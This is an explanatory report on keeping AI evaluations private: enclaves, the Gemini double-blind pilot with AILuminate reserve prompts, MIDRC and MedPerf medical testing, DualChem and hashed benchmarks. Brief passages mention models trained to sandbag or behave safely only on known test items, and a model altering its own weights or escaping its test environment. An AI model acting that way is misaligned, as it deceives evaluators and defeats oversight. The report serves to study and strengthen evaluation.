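When outsiders test a proprietary model, the tester fears for the questions and the developer fears for the weights. Bucknall and colleagues express this mutual privacy problem with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the evaluator's equivalents. The problem exists when both of these conditions hold:

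P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The first condition means that the evaluator requires at least one thing the owner wants to hide, and the second means the reverse.

Besides a model's weights, its owner may want to hide its training methods, training data and safeguards, which are also valuable. Evaluators could use information about all three. They may also want a version of the model without safeguards, to measure its full ability at dangerous tasks, and may want proof that the tested version is the one customers get.

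Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. A developer who knows that the evaluator will count only how many harmful items a classifier catches can make the classifier flag nearly everything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building such checks into AI chips, warns that a developer who has the questions could train a model to do badly on them to hide a dangerous ability, or to behave safely only on those questions.

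Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for private audits protected the developer and neglected the evaluator, and that several required the developer to see everything the auditor did. They attributed the neglect of evaluators in practice partly to bargaining power, because developers agree to outside tests voluntarily and can walk away from terms they dislike.

Some oppose giving evaluators more privacy, arguing that they should work in the open so that others can check the quality of their tests. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling, and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators and that less sensitive tests could be more open. Others argue that developers can help evaluators because they know their models best. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they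 had known more about the auditors' methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

### AILuminate's practice, official and reserve prompts

Most of what is public about the pilot concerns its use of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of companies and academics that develops AI benchmarks and MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on hospitals' data. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the benchmark, which tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, and others use a simple trick, such as claiming that the user is a safety researcher.

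MLCommons divides the English prompts as follows:

| Set | Prompts | Who receives them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, public part | 1,200 | Anyone | Showing what the test contains |
| Practice, remainder | 10,800 | Developers and others on request | Finding problems before the official test |
| Official | 12,000 | The system under test, during testing | Grading |
| Reserve | Not stated | No model until MLCommons needs them | Replacing official prompts and detecting overfitting |

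MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so a model should do about equally well on both. A much higher score on the practice set suggests that the model trained on those prompts, though this check is no more reliable here than with other public–private splits.

A model's grade depends on the share of its answers that break the benchmark's rules. The top grade allows at most 0.1%, or 12 answers in 12,000. A group of AI models judges the answers, and MLCommons keeps the details of that group secret so that developers can't use it as a filter for their own chatbots. In its FAQ, MLCommons says that developers receive only the final grade report, with no list of the prompts their model failed.

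The official prompts still reach the developer if the chatbot runs on the developer's servers. MLCommons asks developers not to record them. It also has to warn developers that the prompts are coming, because thousands of requests for harmful help would set off their abuse detection. MLCommons (2026) describes direct agreements with developers that authorise this traffic. These agreements are hard to avoid, but developers may learn from them which requests belong to the test. A developer could then copy the prompts or have its system treat them with special care.

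The reserve set lets MLCommons recover if official prompts leak or become too easy. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when they stop distinguishing between models, rather than on fixed dates, and was building the first parts of this system during 2026. BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. No model had processed the reserve prompts before the pilot, so they were the least contaminated questions available and the ones MLCommons most needed to keep secret.

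### How an enclave keeps data from the machine's owner

A cloud company could, in principle, read whatever its customers process on its computers. It could also run different software from what the customer asked for and return false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave prevents both.

Protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

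#### Memory encryption

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. If an engineer at the cloud company removed the memory or the disk, they would find only scrambled data, because no software, including the cloud company's own, can read the key out of the chip.

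#### Measurement

Encryption does not protect the data if the enclave's own software leaks it. For example, if the software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the program after the tester had checked it. The tester therefore needs to know exactly what software the enclave is running.

The enclave loads its software in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Before handing over control, each layer calculates a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes.

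#### Reproducible builds

A hash can show that two copies of a program are identical, but not what the program does. The programmers therefore publish the source code and a build process that always produces the same file, so anyone can read the code, build the program and compare hashes. A tester without the skills to do this can rely on someone else's build. If the operator has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

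#### Attestation

The chip signs a report that contains the hashes. Before sending any data, each party checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hashes match the software it expects. Each party also sends a random number that the report must include, so nobody can reuse an old report. The report contains a new public key created by the enclave, which lets the party set up an encrypted connection to that enclave and no other machine.

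Only the chip companies can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, because the source is secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for these. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already trust the chip company's signature, and because every customer gets the same code, so a cloud company can't alter it to spy on one tester.

If everything works, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data or fake a result. Researchers have published several kinds of attack on enclave hardware. But *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.), a report on an earlier trial, argues that these discoveries helped the technology mature.

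### Two organisations that hide their code from each other

These measures protect one user from a cloud company, but a double-blind test also has to protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues begin with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that takes both balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would read the program, use attestation to confirm that the enclave was running it, and then send their balance.

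In an AI test, the programs themselves contain secrets. The developer's code may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's may reveal how it scores answers. Each wants to keep some of its code private, but cannot safely approve the other's code without reading it.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each party redact parts of its code. Even secret code consists mostly of small operations that open-source libraries provide, such as adding two tables of numbers. The parties agree on an allow-list of operations that cannot send data out of the enclave, and software then confirms that the redacted parts use only those operations. The evaluator therefore knows that the developer's hidden code can't send the questions out of the enclave, even without knowing what the code calculates.

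The evaluator's hidden code needs a stricter list of allowed operations, because the evaluator usually receives the results and its code could copy the model's weights into them without using the network. Trask and colleagues specify that the allowed operations must also not leak intellectual property, but they don't explain how to decide which operations qualify.

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, manages the process:

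1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them starts and pays for the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party requests the attestation report and checks it.
3. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions, such as a fake model or invented questions in the right format.
4. Each party uploads its real model or questions, along with its code, redacted where necessary.
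5. Each party reads the visible part of the other's code, checks the proof that the hidden part uses only allowed operations, and approves the test.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed.
7. The enclave shuts down.

The approval step partly assures a developer that an evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The developer can read in advance what the evaluator's code will do, without having to see the questions, but it still has to trust the evaluator about the questions.

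### The tests on Gemini

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the smaller Gemini models, on a virtual machine in Google's cloud. An Intel processor encrypted the machine's main memory, and the model ran on a single NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and its own enclave features.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test with AILuminate's reserve prompts. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of leading AI models (Fortune, 2026). The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content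 that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, so readers can't tell from their paper how safely Gemini answered. They don't give the number of prompts or say who graded the answers in Singapore's test. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the paper for the pilot's "findings", but these concern the method.

A score would have meant little anyway without the number of prompts. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets AILuminate's top standard of 0.1% bad answers, a tester needs to run about 3,000 prompts without getting one. Scores also depend on the grader, and MLCommons cites research that attributes 44 to 61% of the variance in safety evaluations to disagreement between evaluators over individual items. Because AVERI's staff did the grading, their results would not be directly comparable with official AILuminate grades, which come from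 MLCommons' group of AI judges.

The general design sends only overall results to the evaluator, but in the pilot AVERI received the model's full answers. This allowed its staff to grade them, but it also meant that AVERI held copies of the prompts and answers outside the enclave, which could not protect them there. MLCommons had to rely on AVERI to keep its reserve prompts secret, much as it would rely on any contractor.

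### What AVERI had to take on trust

In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. OpenMined's announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, adds that Google could not see the responses either. The technical paper qualifies these claims, describing several points at which AVERI had to trust Google.

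The most serious limitation concerns Google's code. The allow-list requires the hidden code to use only operations from open-source libraries, but Gemini's code also uses Google's proprietary libraries. Trask and colleagues judged that replacing these would take too much engineering for this project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the uninspected part used only permitted operations. That part ran in the same enclave as the prompts and had to process them in readable form. Google's model server exchanged messages through a channel that works only between programs on the same machine, but this alone doesn't rule out that a program opened another connection.

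AVERI knowingly accepted this gap. Bucknall and colleagues' point about bargaining power seems relevant, since the alternative was presumably no pilot.

The operating system was also hard to verify. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But the build requires private signing keys, so nobody without them can reproduce the exact file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not build that version itself.

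Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google supplied part of the evidence that it could not see the prompts. In the ideal design, each party does its own checking. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that AI companies should not check their own work on safety and security.

These weaknesses are more serious in combination. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from Google, which was the model's developer, the cloud company and the supplier of the uninspected code. Nothing suggests that Google tried to obtain the prompts, but it might have been able to do so without the chip manufacturer's help, depending on what the enclave allowed its programs to send out.

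The pilot protects against accidents, such as prompts passing from an API's logs into training data, better than a promise not to keep logs. The enclave's temporary keys disappear when the test ends, so leaving a copy behind would probably require someone to write code for that purpose or make an unusual mistake in the uninspected part. This protection matters because much contamination seems to be accidental.

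Google took less risk than "double-blind" might suggest, because Gemini's weights never left its own cloud. A developer without its own cloud would have to put its weights on another company's machines, although many already do so to serve customers. The pilot also does not show whether a developer would load its weights into an enclave run by a government or a competitor.

Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the same as those behind Google's public service. Without such a check, a developer could submit a specially prepared model for testing. An enclave could help, since a developer could publish a hash of the tested weights and later prove that its public service uses the same ones.

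All of the published accounts come from participants. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the first author lists both Google and OpenMined, whose early funders include Google. This is normal for a joint technical project, but outsiders can't independently confirm that the protections worked, because they have no prompts, scores or full code to examine and can't rebuild the operating system.

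#### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on one graphics processor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, which is more than 12 H100 processors can hold. Trask and colleagues want to extend the method to clusters of machines with encrypted connections. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that clusters create new ways for information to leak, because an observer might learn something about a model from the timing of messages between processors.

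The pilot's write-up takes its claim that enclaves slow a model down by less than 5% from a 2023 technical blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and reports no measurement of its own. The figure may be accurate for one H100, but it gives little idea of the slowdown on a large cluster, where encrypting the traffic between machines adds work.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test highly advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or break out of its test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the test would halt immediately. However, the measurement they describe happens when software loads. To detect later changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring during the test, and the paper does not describe how.

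### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had tried a similar process two years earlier with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In that test, GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential data.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
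| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Private prompts from AILuminate and Singapore |
| Secret assets | None | Weights and prompts |
| Graphics processor | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Code hidden from the other party | None | Part of Google's code |

The 2026 pilot was a much harder test of whether organisations would trust the method than the trial with GPT-2 and five public questions, where a complete failure would have harmed nobody. In the pilot, Google's security and legal staff had to approve the use of real weights, and MLCommons had to risk prompts it could not easily replace.

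The earlier trial, though, came closer to the ideal in two respects. Both sides could read all the code, and neither owned the cloud or the services that checked the enclave. The 2024 team could do this because it had no secrets to protect. Anthropic revealed GPT-2's design but would not want to reveal the design of its own models, and the team listed hiding a model's design as future work.

### Why agreements and code review take longer than the test

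Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the 2024 trial. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The 2026 paper also concludes that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, are now the main bottleneck. It gives no figures for the time lawyers and engineers spent, so the 2024 timing of 28 minutes remains the only measurement. That figure probably understates the problem, since it included no legal negotiation over real trade secrets.

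The design creates the bottleneck. An enclave will run a harmful program if both parties approve it, so people have to read the code and decide whether it is safe. The parties' lawyers also have to agree on who receives the results, what they may publish and who is liable if something leaks. A new test or a new model may require new code, which then has to be reviewed.

The claim that computing is no longer the obstacle also applies better to speed than to engineering in general. Google left some of its code uninspected because rewriting it was too much work. Reviewers won't know what that code does unless someone rewrites it, however long they spend on the visible code.

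Participants in the 2024 trial asked for something as simple as the padlock icon that web browsers show for an encrypted connection, and the 2026 paper adopts this as a long-term goal. Such an icon could save users from comparing hashes by hand. It could confirm that an enclave is running the approved software, but someone would still have to decide which software to approve. A browser's padlock has a similar limit, since it shows that the connection is secure but not that the website is honest.

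### NIST's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined became public on 27 March 2026, five months before Google announced the pilot. NIST plans to use PySyft and later software to run evaluations in which the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. It expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including how much they raise workers' productivity.

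The announcement sets no dates and names no model or dataset. CAISI did not take part in the Gemini pilot, and OpenMined mentions neither CAISI nor NIST in its account of the pilot or its list of past partners. Neither organisation's announcement describes an evaluation or standard from the agreement, which has so far publicly produced only a research plan.

NIST could still help with a weakness in the pilot, the tester's reliance on the developer's own service for attestation checks. It could run the checks itself or publish software that lets each tester run them. It could also publish a standard contract and a vetted allow-list for many developers and data providers to use. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is supposed to run hundreds of tests automatically, which would be impossible if every new pair of model and dataset needed separate legal work and code review.

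## Medical images: testing on patient data that stays protected

The Gemini pilot protected prompts written for a test, but testers of medical AI need scans of real patients, which hospitals rarely share. In *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, Kinahan counts 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 723 of them for radiology. Kinahan blames past failures of medical imaging AI partly on mislabelled scans and on duplicates that appeared in both the training and test data.

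Two projects try to test developers' models independently without giving developers the test scans. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) gathers scans from many hospitals and holds some of them back for testing. MedPerf, the MLCommons platform, sends the model to each hospital.

### MIDRC's split collection

Three American societies of radiologists and medical physicists set up MIDRC in August 2020 to speed up AI research on COVID-19. The imaging institute of the US National Institutes of Health funds it. MIDRC receives scans and patient details without names, puts about 80% in an open collection that anyone can download, and sequesters the other 20%.

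Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023), in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*, describe how MIDRC splits each new batch:

1. It checks whether it already holds scans of a patient. If so, the new scans join the old ones, so no patient appears in both collections.
2. It sorts the remaining patients into groups that share the same hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity.
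3. Within each group, it assigns patients at random, about 80% to the open collection and 20% to the sequestered one.

MIDRC assigns cases to the test set when the data arrive, according to *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*. Nobody can therefore choose those cases after seeing how models perform on them.

Baughan and colleagues simulated the split 2,000 times on 5,000 patients, leaving out the hospital as a variable. The two collections matched better than they would have after a simple random draw, except in very rare groups. The six remaining variables allow 9,072 combinations, nearly twice the number of patients, and many therefore contained one patient or none. When a combination contains only one patient, the method assigns that patient at random.

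Because the split puts each hospital's patients into both collections, a model trained on the open one can learn patterns specific to the hospitals and scanners that also supply the test scans. The sequestered scans can therefore show how the model does on new patients, but not how it would do at a hospital that has not contributed to MIDRC. Baughan and colleagues plan to vary the mix of patients, which helps with differences in age or race but doesn't add scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

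#### From request to report

To request a test, a developer needs a finished algorithm and a specific clinical task and intended population. According to Kinahan, the developer submits a request, MIDRC advises on the test and runs the algorithm in an isolated environment, and reports go to the developer and the FDA. The developer gets only summary results, with nothing about individual patients.

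For each test, MIDRC selects a pool of patients from its sequestered collection to match the intended population, then draws the test set from that pool at random. In a trial of this method, MIDRC's researchers started with 9,504 people and wanted a pool that matched the US census to within 1%. For a test of whether a model can detect COVID, only 971 people remained, from whom they drew 100. A second set of 100 drawn from the same pool shared about 10% of its patients with the first.

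Drawing new patients for each test makes it harder for a developer to learn the answers from repeated scores. But a pool of 971 patients contains only nine separate sets of 100, and a set that small gives a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, its true accuracy could easily be six points higher or lower.

A good result at MIDRC does not give an algorithm FDA clearance. Baughan and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, write that the sequestered data could help introduce new algorithms faster if regulators accept it. A developer can ask the FDA for feedback before formally applying, and would be wise to ask then whether a MIDRC test would count.

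Kinahan does not say whether the FDA receives every report or only those the developer chooses to forward. If developers can choose, they can keep requesting tests until they get a lucky sample and forward only that report, much as developers on Chatbot Arena could publish only their best variant.

#### Size and results so far

According to MIDRC (2023), the sequestered collection held about 20,000 imaging studies in January 2023. By September, it held more than 29,000. By Kinahan's count, the whole project had received 567,397 studies by 11 February 2025 and released 189,997 of them. The rest, about two-thirds, were still going through quality checks and harmonisation. The total received is equivalent to less than 0.1% of the 607 million imaging procedures performed in the United States in 2023.

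MIDRC does not appear to have published a completed test of a commercial product. Kinahan's diagram of the process has a score of 0.82 but no algorithm name, and seems to be an example. MIDRC has run contests, including one it reported in September 2023, in which more than 60 teams registered and nine submitted final code for testing. A researcher from the second-placed entry was then to work with MIDRC on a mock FDA submission. A mock submission can show which documents are missing, but not how the FDA would treat a real submission.

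Outside researchers can judge the quality of the hidden data better here than in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation. They can't see the sequestered scans, but they can download the open ones. Both sets went through the same checks, and MIDRC split them at random. If researchers find that 5% of the open labels are wrong, the sequestered labels probably have a similar error rate.

### MedPerf: the model travels to the hospital

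Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, explain why many hospitals would not send scans to a central collection. A hospital that shares data risks theft, legal trouble and bad publicity, and has to pay to prepare the data. If the resulting product succeeds, most of the profit may go to its developer.

They propose federated evaluation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own data and shares only the scores. A test goes through these steps:

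1. A committee defines the benchmark and supplies containers that prepare the data, run a reference model and calculate the scores. An administrator has to approve the benchmark.
2. Each hospital prepares its own scans with the supplied program and registers the dataset on a central server. The scans stay at the hospital.
3. Developers register their trained models, also packed in containers.
4. The hospital runs the models on its own computers, which can be offline during the test.
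5. The hospital approves the results by hand before sharing them with the benchmark's organisers.

Karargyris and colleagues consider this much safer than federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together by exchanging updates to its weights. Scores usually contain far less information than those updates. A hospital can also more easily check exactly what the program has produced, because no connection is open during the test.

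#### The pilots

The largest early trial of MedPerf was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, which tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. The models outlined brain tumours on scans. Smaller pilots covered brain tumours, the pancreas and the stages of surgical operations. The brain and pancreas pilots used public datasets, and each "data owner" represented one public source, so these pilots tested the software but put no private records at risk. The surgery pilot included private data.

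Participants mostly liked the system but complained about sparse documentation and poor error messages. Organisers had so little information about each dataset that they had to check by hand whether a model and a dataset were compatible.

In a later study, MLCommons used MedPerf to test a brain tumour model on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe. The model had been trained on 10,208 scans from 53 sites. Staff at each hospital followed instructions in a web browser, and the study's leader reported no significant delays related to technical support. MLCommons gives no accuracy figures for the model.

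In the FeTS work, a model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another, according to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026). Testers need many hospitals because a test at the first one alone would have made the model look ready for use. MIDRC's split could miss a failure like this if the second hospital had never contributed scans.

#### Protected hardware

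Sending a model to hospitals exposes it to copying. If all 41 models in the FeTS challenge had run at all 32 sites, the organisers would have handed out 1,312 copies. Academic teams may not mind, but a company with a commercial product probably would.

In August 2026, Google and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs in secure enclaves on Google's cloud. It uses the same type of graphics processor as the Gemini pilot. Mitchell reports that neither the hospitals nor Google can view the patient data or the model's code during a test. Brain tumour researchers in the FeTS project already use it, although Mitchell doesn't say how many models or scans they have tested with it.

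MLCommons describes MedPerf as a system in which medical data never leave the hospital's premises, but in this version the hospital must send its scans, encrypted, to Google's cloud for testing. The hospital then relies on the hardware and on Google's set-up of it to protect the scans. Google has less reason to look at the test data than it had in the Gemini pilot, as long as the models belong to someone else. If a hospital tested one of Google's own medical models, Google would have the same conflict of interest as in that pilot.

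A hospital might avoid the cloud by hosting the enclave itself. MLCommons built an earlier prototype in which the data owner places a dataset in an enclave, on its own premises or in a cloud, together with rules for its use. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, by Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, instead uses a cryptographic method called secure two-party computation, in which a hospital and a developer jointly calculate a model's output without revealing the scan or the model to each other. This method removes the need to trust a chip company, but it is usually much slower than ordinary computation.

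Models that run only behind their developer's API are harder to test with MedPerf. Karargyris and colleagues suggest that hospitals could reach them through cloud services that comply with medical privacy law. Hospitals would then be sending scans to the model, which MedPerf was meant to prevent.

### What central and local custody cost

The main advantage of central custody is control over the sample. MIDRC can draw patients from many hospitals to match the population a product is meant for. In MedPerf, the organisers can write rules for choosing scans, but they can't easily tell whether a hospital followed them. A hospital that leaves out blurred or difficult scans, perhaps because they take longer to prepare, will make every model look better.

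Labels are also easier to keep consistent when the data is all in one place. MedPerf gives every hospital the same preparation program, but *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares platforms for medical research, rates MedPerf as only partly able to harmonise data. A gap like the one between 95% and 63% is therefore hard to interpret. The second hospital may have had different patients or scanners, or its doctors may have drawn the edges of tumours differently. An outsider would need to see both sets of scans to find out, and neither hospital has to share them.

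With local custody, a hospital doesn't have to give anyone else a copy of its records. This also limits the damage from a break-in, since a thief who gets into one hospital's system gets only that hospital's scans. But the hospital has to do more of the work, which requires staff to prepare the data and check the results, and computers that can run the model. Hospitals with little money may drop out, and then the test no longer covers their patients. A hospital that contributes to MIDRC can leave more of this work to the centre. The centre's backlog of 377,400 studies gives some idea of how much work is involved.

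With central custody, developers have to trust one host with the model instead of dozens. The enclave version of MedPerf narrows this difference but requires extra trust in the hardware.

### Why removing names does not make a scan anonymous

Medical image files usually include the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number, and some scanners also print such details on the image itself. Software can remove most of these details, but not reliably all of them. In one contest, organisers planted invented identifiers in real scans, and the programs from the ten teams that finished got between 97.91% and 99.93% of the required actions right. At the best team's rate, a collection that needed a million such actions would still contain about 700 mistakes.

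A medical image may identify a patient even after a hospital removes every identifying detail from the record. A scan of the head often includes the face, which software can reconstruct and compare with photographs. Researchers can cut the face out of a brain scan, but they can't cut the ribs and old injuries out of a chest X-ray, and these may help someone match it to another X-ray of the same person. Images can also reveal details that a hospital has deleted from the record. Baughan and colleagues cite studies in which AI recognised patients' race and other characteristics from medical images.

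The remaining details can together identify someone. Few patients at any one hospital will share the same age band, ethnicity, type of scan and test result, and a relative or employer may know enough to pick one out. MIDRC also has to link all of a patient's visits so that the same person doesn't end up in both collections. This protects the test, but the linked visits form a longer and more recognisable history.

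Sequestering the scans greatly reduces these risks because outsiders never receive the files. The open 80% of MIDRC has no such protection. Removing names also does not address the objection about consent that researchers raised against NIST's face recognition tests.

### How results for small groups expose patients

A host can keep every scan secret and still reveal something about a patient through the results. Suppose it reports that 48 of 100 patients had COVID, and that 47 of the 99 patients under 85 had it. The one patient aged 85 or over must then have had COVID, so anyone who knows that this person was in the test learns their diagnosis.

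Even a missing number in a test report can reveal patients' health status. Reports often give a model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, for each group. Sensitivity is undefined for a group with no sick patients, so a blank in the table may mean that everyone in the group was healthy.

Such small groups are common in medical data. The 5,000 patients in Baughan and colleagues' simulation included 17 American Indians or Alaska Natives and 15 Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders. A 20% share of either group is about three people. MIDRC's rule of reporting only summary results does not protect these patients if the summary lists each group separately, and Baughan and colleagues mention no minimum group size. MedPerf's results can be riskier when organisers publish them by hospital. A group that makes up 0.3% of patients would account for about five of the 1,568 scans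 in the brain tumour study, or less than one per site.

The usual remedy is to withhold results for groups below a set size. The host must also withhold or merge results for some larger groups, or readers can recover the withheld figure by subtraction. The host can also add random noise to the results, as in the reusable holdout.

Regulators and patients have good reason to want results for each group, because a model may work badly for some groups. But a result from three patients would tell them very little, because even if a model gets all three right, its true accuracy in that group could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Testing more patients from the group improves both privacy and precision, and this is easier with a large central collection. If 0.3% of MIDRC's 29,000 sequestered studies came from one such group, a tester would have nearly 90 studies to use. Hospitals using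 MedPerf could get part of this benefit by combining their counts before publication.

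## National security tests: dangerous questions and undisclosed rules

A leaked medical scan mainly harms the patient, but a leaked test about chemical weapons or hacking could help an attacker harm people who have no connection to the test. Governments that test AI models for dangerous abilities therefore have a strong reason to hide the test items. In 2026 the US government also refused to publish the rules of its programme for testing new models before release, but its reasons for doing so are weaker.

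### DualChem

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or an attack. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). CAISSI and other government experts advised on what the test should cover.

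Scale tested about 30 leading models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. They usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

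With 600 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of only about four points, but it is less clear what the score means. Scale presents DualChem as a measure of uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing novices who had a model with novices who did not. Accuracy shows only what a model could tell a novice, who might find the same facts in a textbook or fail in the laboratory despite correct instructions. FedScoop mentions no experiment with novices and does not explain how Scale scored refusals. If Scale counted them as wrong answers, a cautious model would appear to know less than it does.

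The summary results and a paper on the findings are public. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions are "held out". He was explaining how to stop models from learning the test, not how to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Once the test is retired, it no longer needs that protection, but questions that are still dangerous have to stay secret.

FedScoop does not report who besides Scale may run DualChem, or whether Scale accessed the models through their developers' APIs. If it did, the developers received the questions during the first round of testing, so the dataset is no longer fully held out.

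Scale also has a commercial interest in whether governments need such tests. It builds testing systems for public agencies and companies, and Fenkell said it could "easily" make more benchmarks in any field the government cares about. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* promotes the company's earlier work for government AI institutes. PhD-level reviewers checked DualChem's questions, but expert review missed many errors in FrontierMath. Chemists with no stake in DualChem would need to see the questions before anyone could be confident in the scores.

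### How a question can be dangerous

An answer key is the most obvious hazard. Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks* that a conventional benchmark on bioterrorism would amount to a public list of frequently asked questions on the subject, with correct answers.

Questions alone can also do harm by drawing attention to a promising line of attack. Bricman cites an *Atlantic* article about an al-Qaeda hard drive. The article quotes a message saying that the group noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly warned that they were easy to make. Hiding the answer may even make a question more attractive, since some people will try to uncover whatever an expert has tried to hide.

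A complete test can be more useful to an attacker than its individual answers, because the attacker could use it to train a model. Bricman suggests that a model that can answer new questions would be a more general tool than a fixed list of answers.

These risks vary from one question to the next. An ambiguous question about making proteins may be no more dangerous than a university exam question, while a hacking task built around an unpatched flaw in real software would reveal the flaw. A host that sorts its questions by danger can publish some of the less dangerous ones as samples.

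### Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

Bricman proposes a way for anyone to run a dangerous test without receiving the answers. It relies on hashes, which enclaves also use to identify software. A computer can calculate a hash from a text but cannot turn the hash back into the text. Websites store passwords as hashes so that a thief who steals the list cannot simply read them.

A hashed benchmark, or "hashmark", takes four steps to make:

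1. Several experts write questions, hash the answers and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts hash their answers to these too, and leave blank any they are unsure of.
3. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered, or for which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

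The auditor never sees an answer in readable form. To test a model, a researcher hashes its answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

For example, an expert could combine the harmless question "Which chemical element has the symbol W?" with the answer "tungsten" and publish the hash, a string of random-looking characters. Hashing the question with a model's answer produces the same string if the model also answers "tungsten". But "wolfram", another name for the same element, produces a completely different string and gets no credit, so the experts have to agree on an exact format, including capital letters.

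Combining the question with the answer before hashing, which cryptographers call salting, forces an attacker to hash each guess again for every question. Otherwise, the attacker could hash "tungsten" once and search the whole benchmark for the result.

The attacker can still guess answers, so Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash, with settings at which one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. At that speed, an honest tester could check one answer to each of 600 questions in ten hours. The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every possible answer to one question.

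| Type of answer | Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A chemical element | 118 | About 2 hours | 1 minute |
| A name from a list of 100,000 chemicals | 100,000 | 69 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 397,000 years | 397 years |

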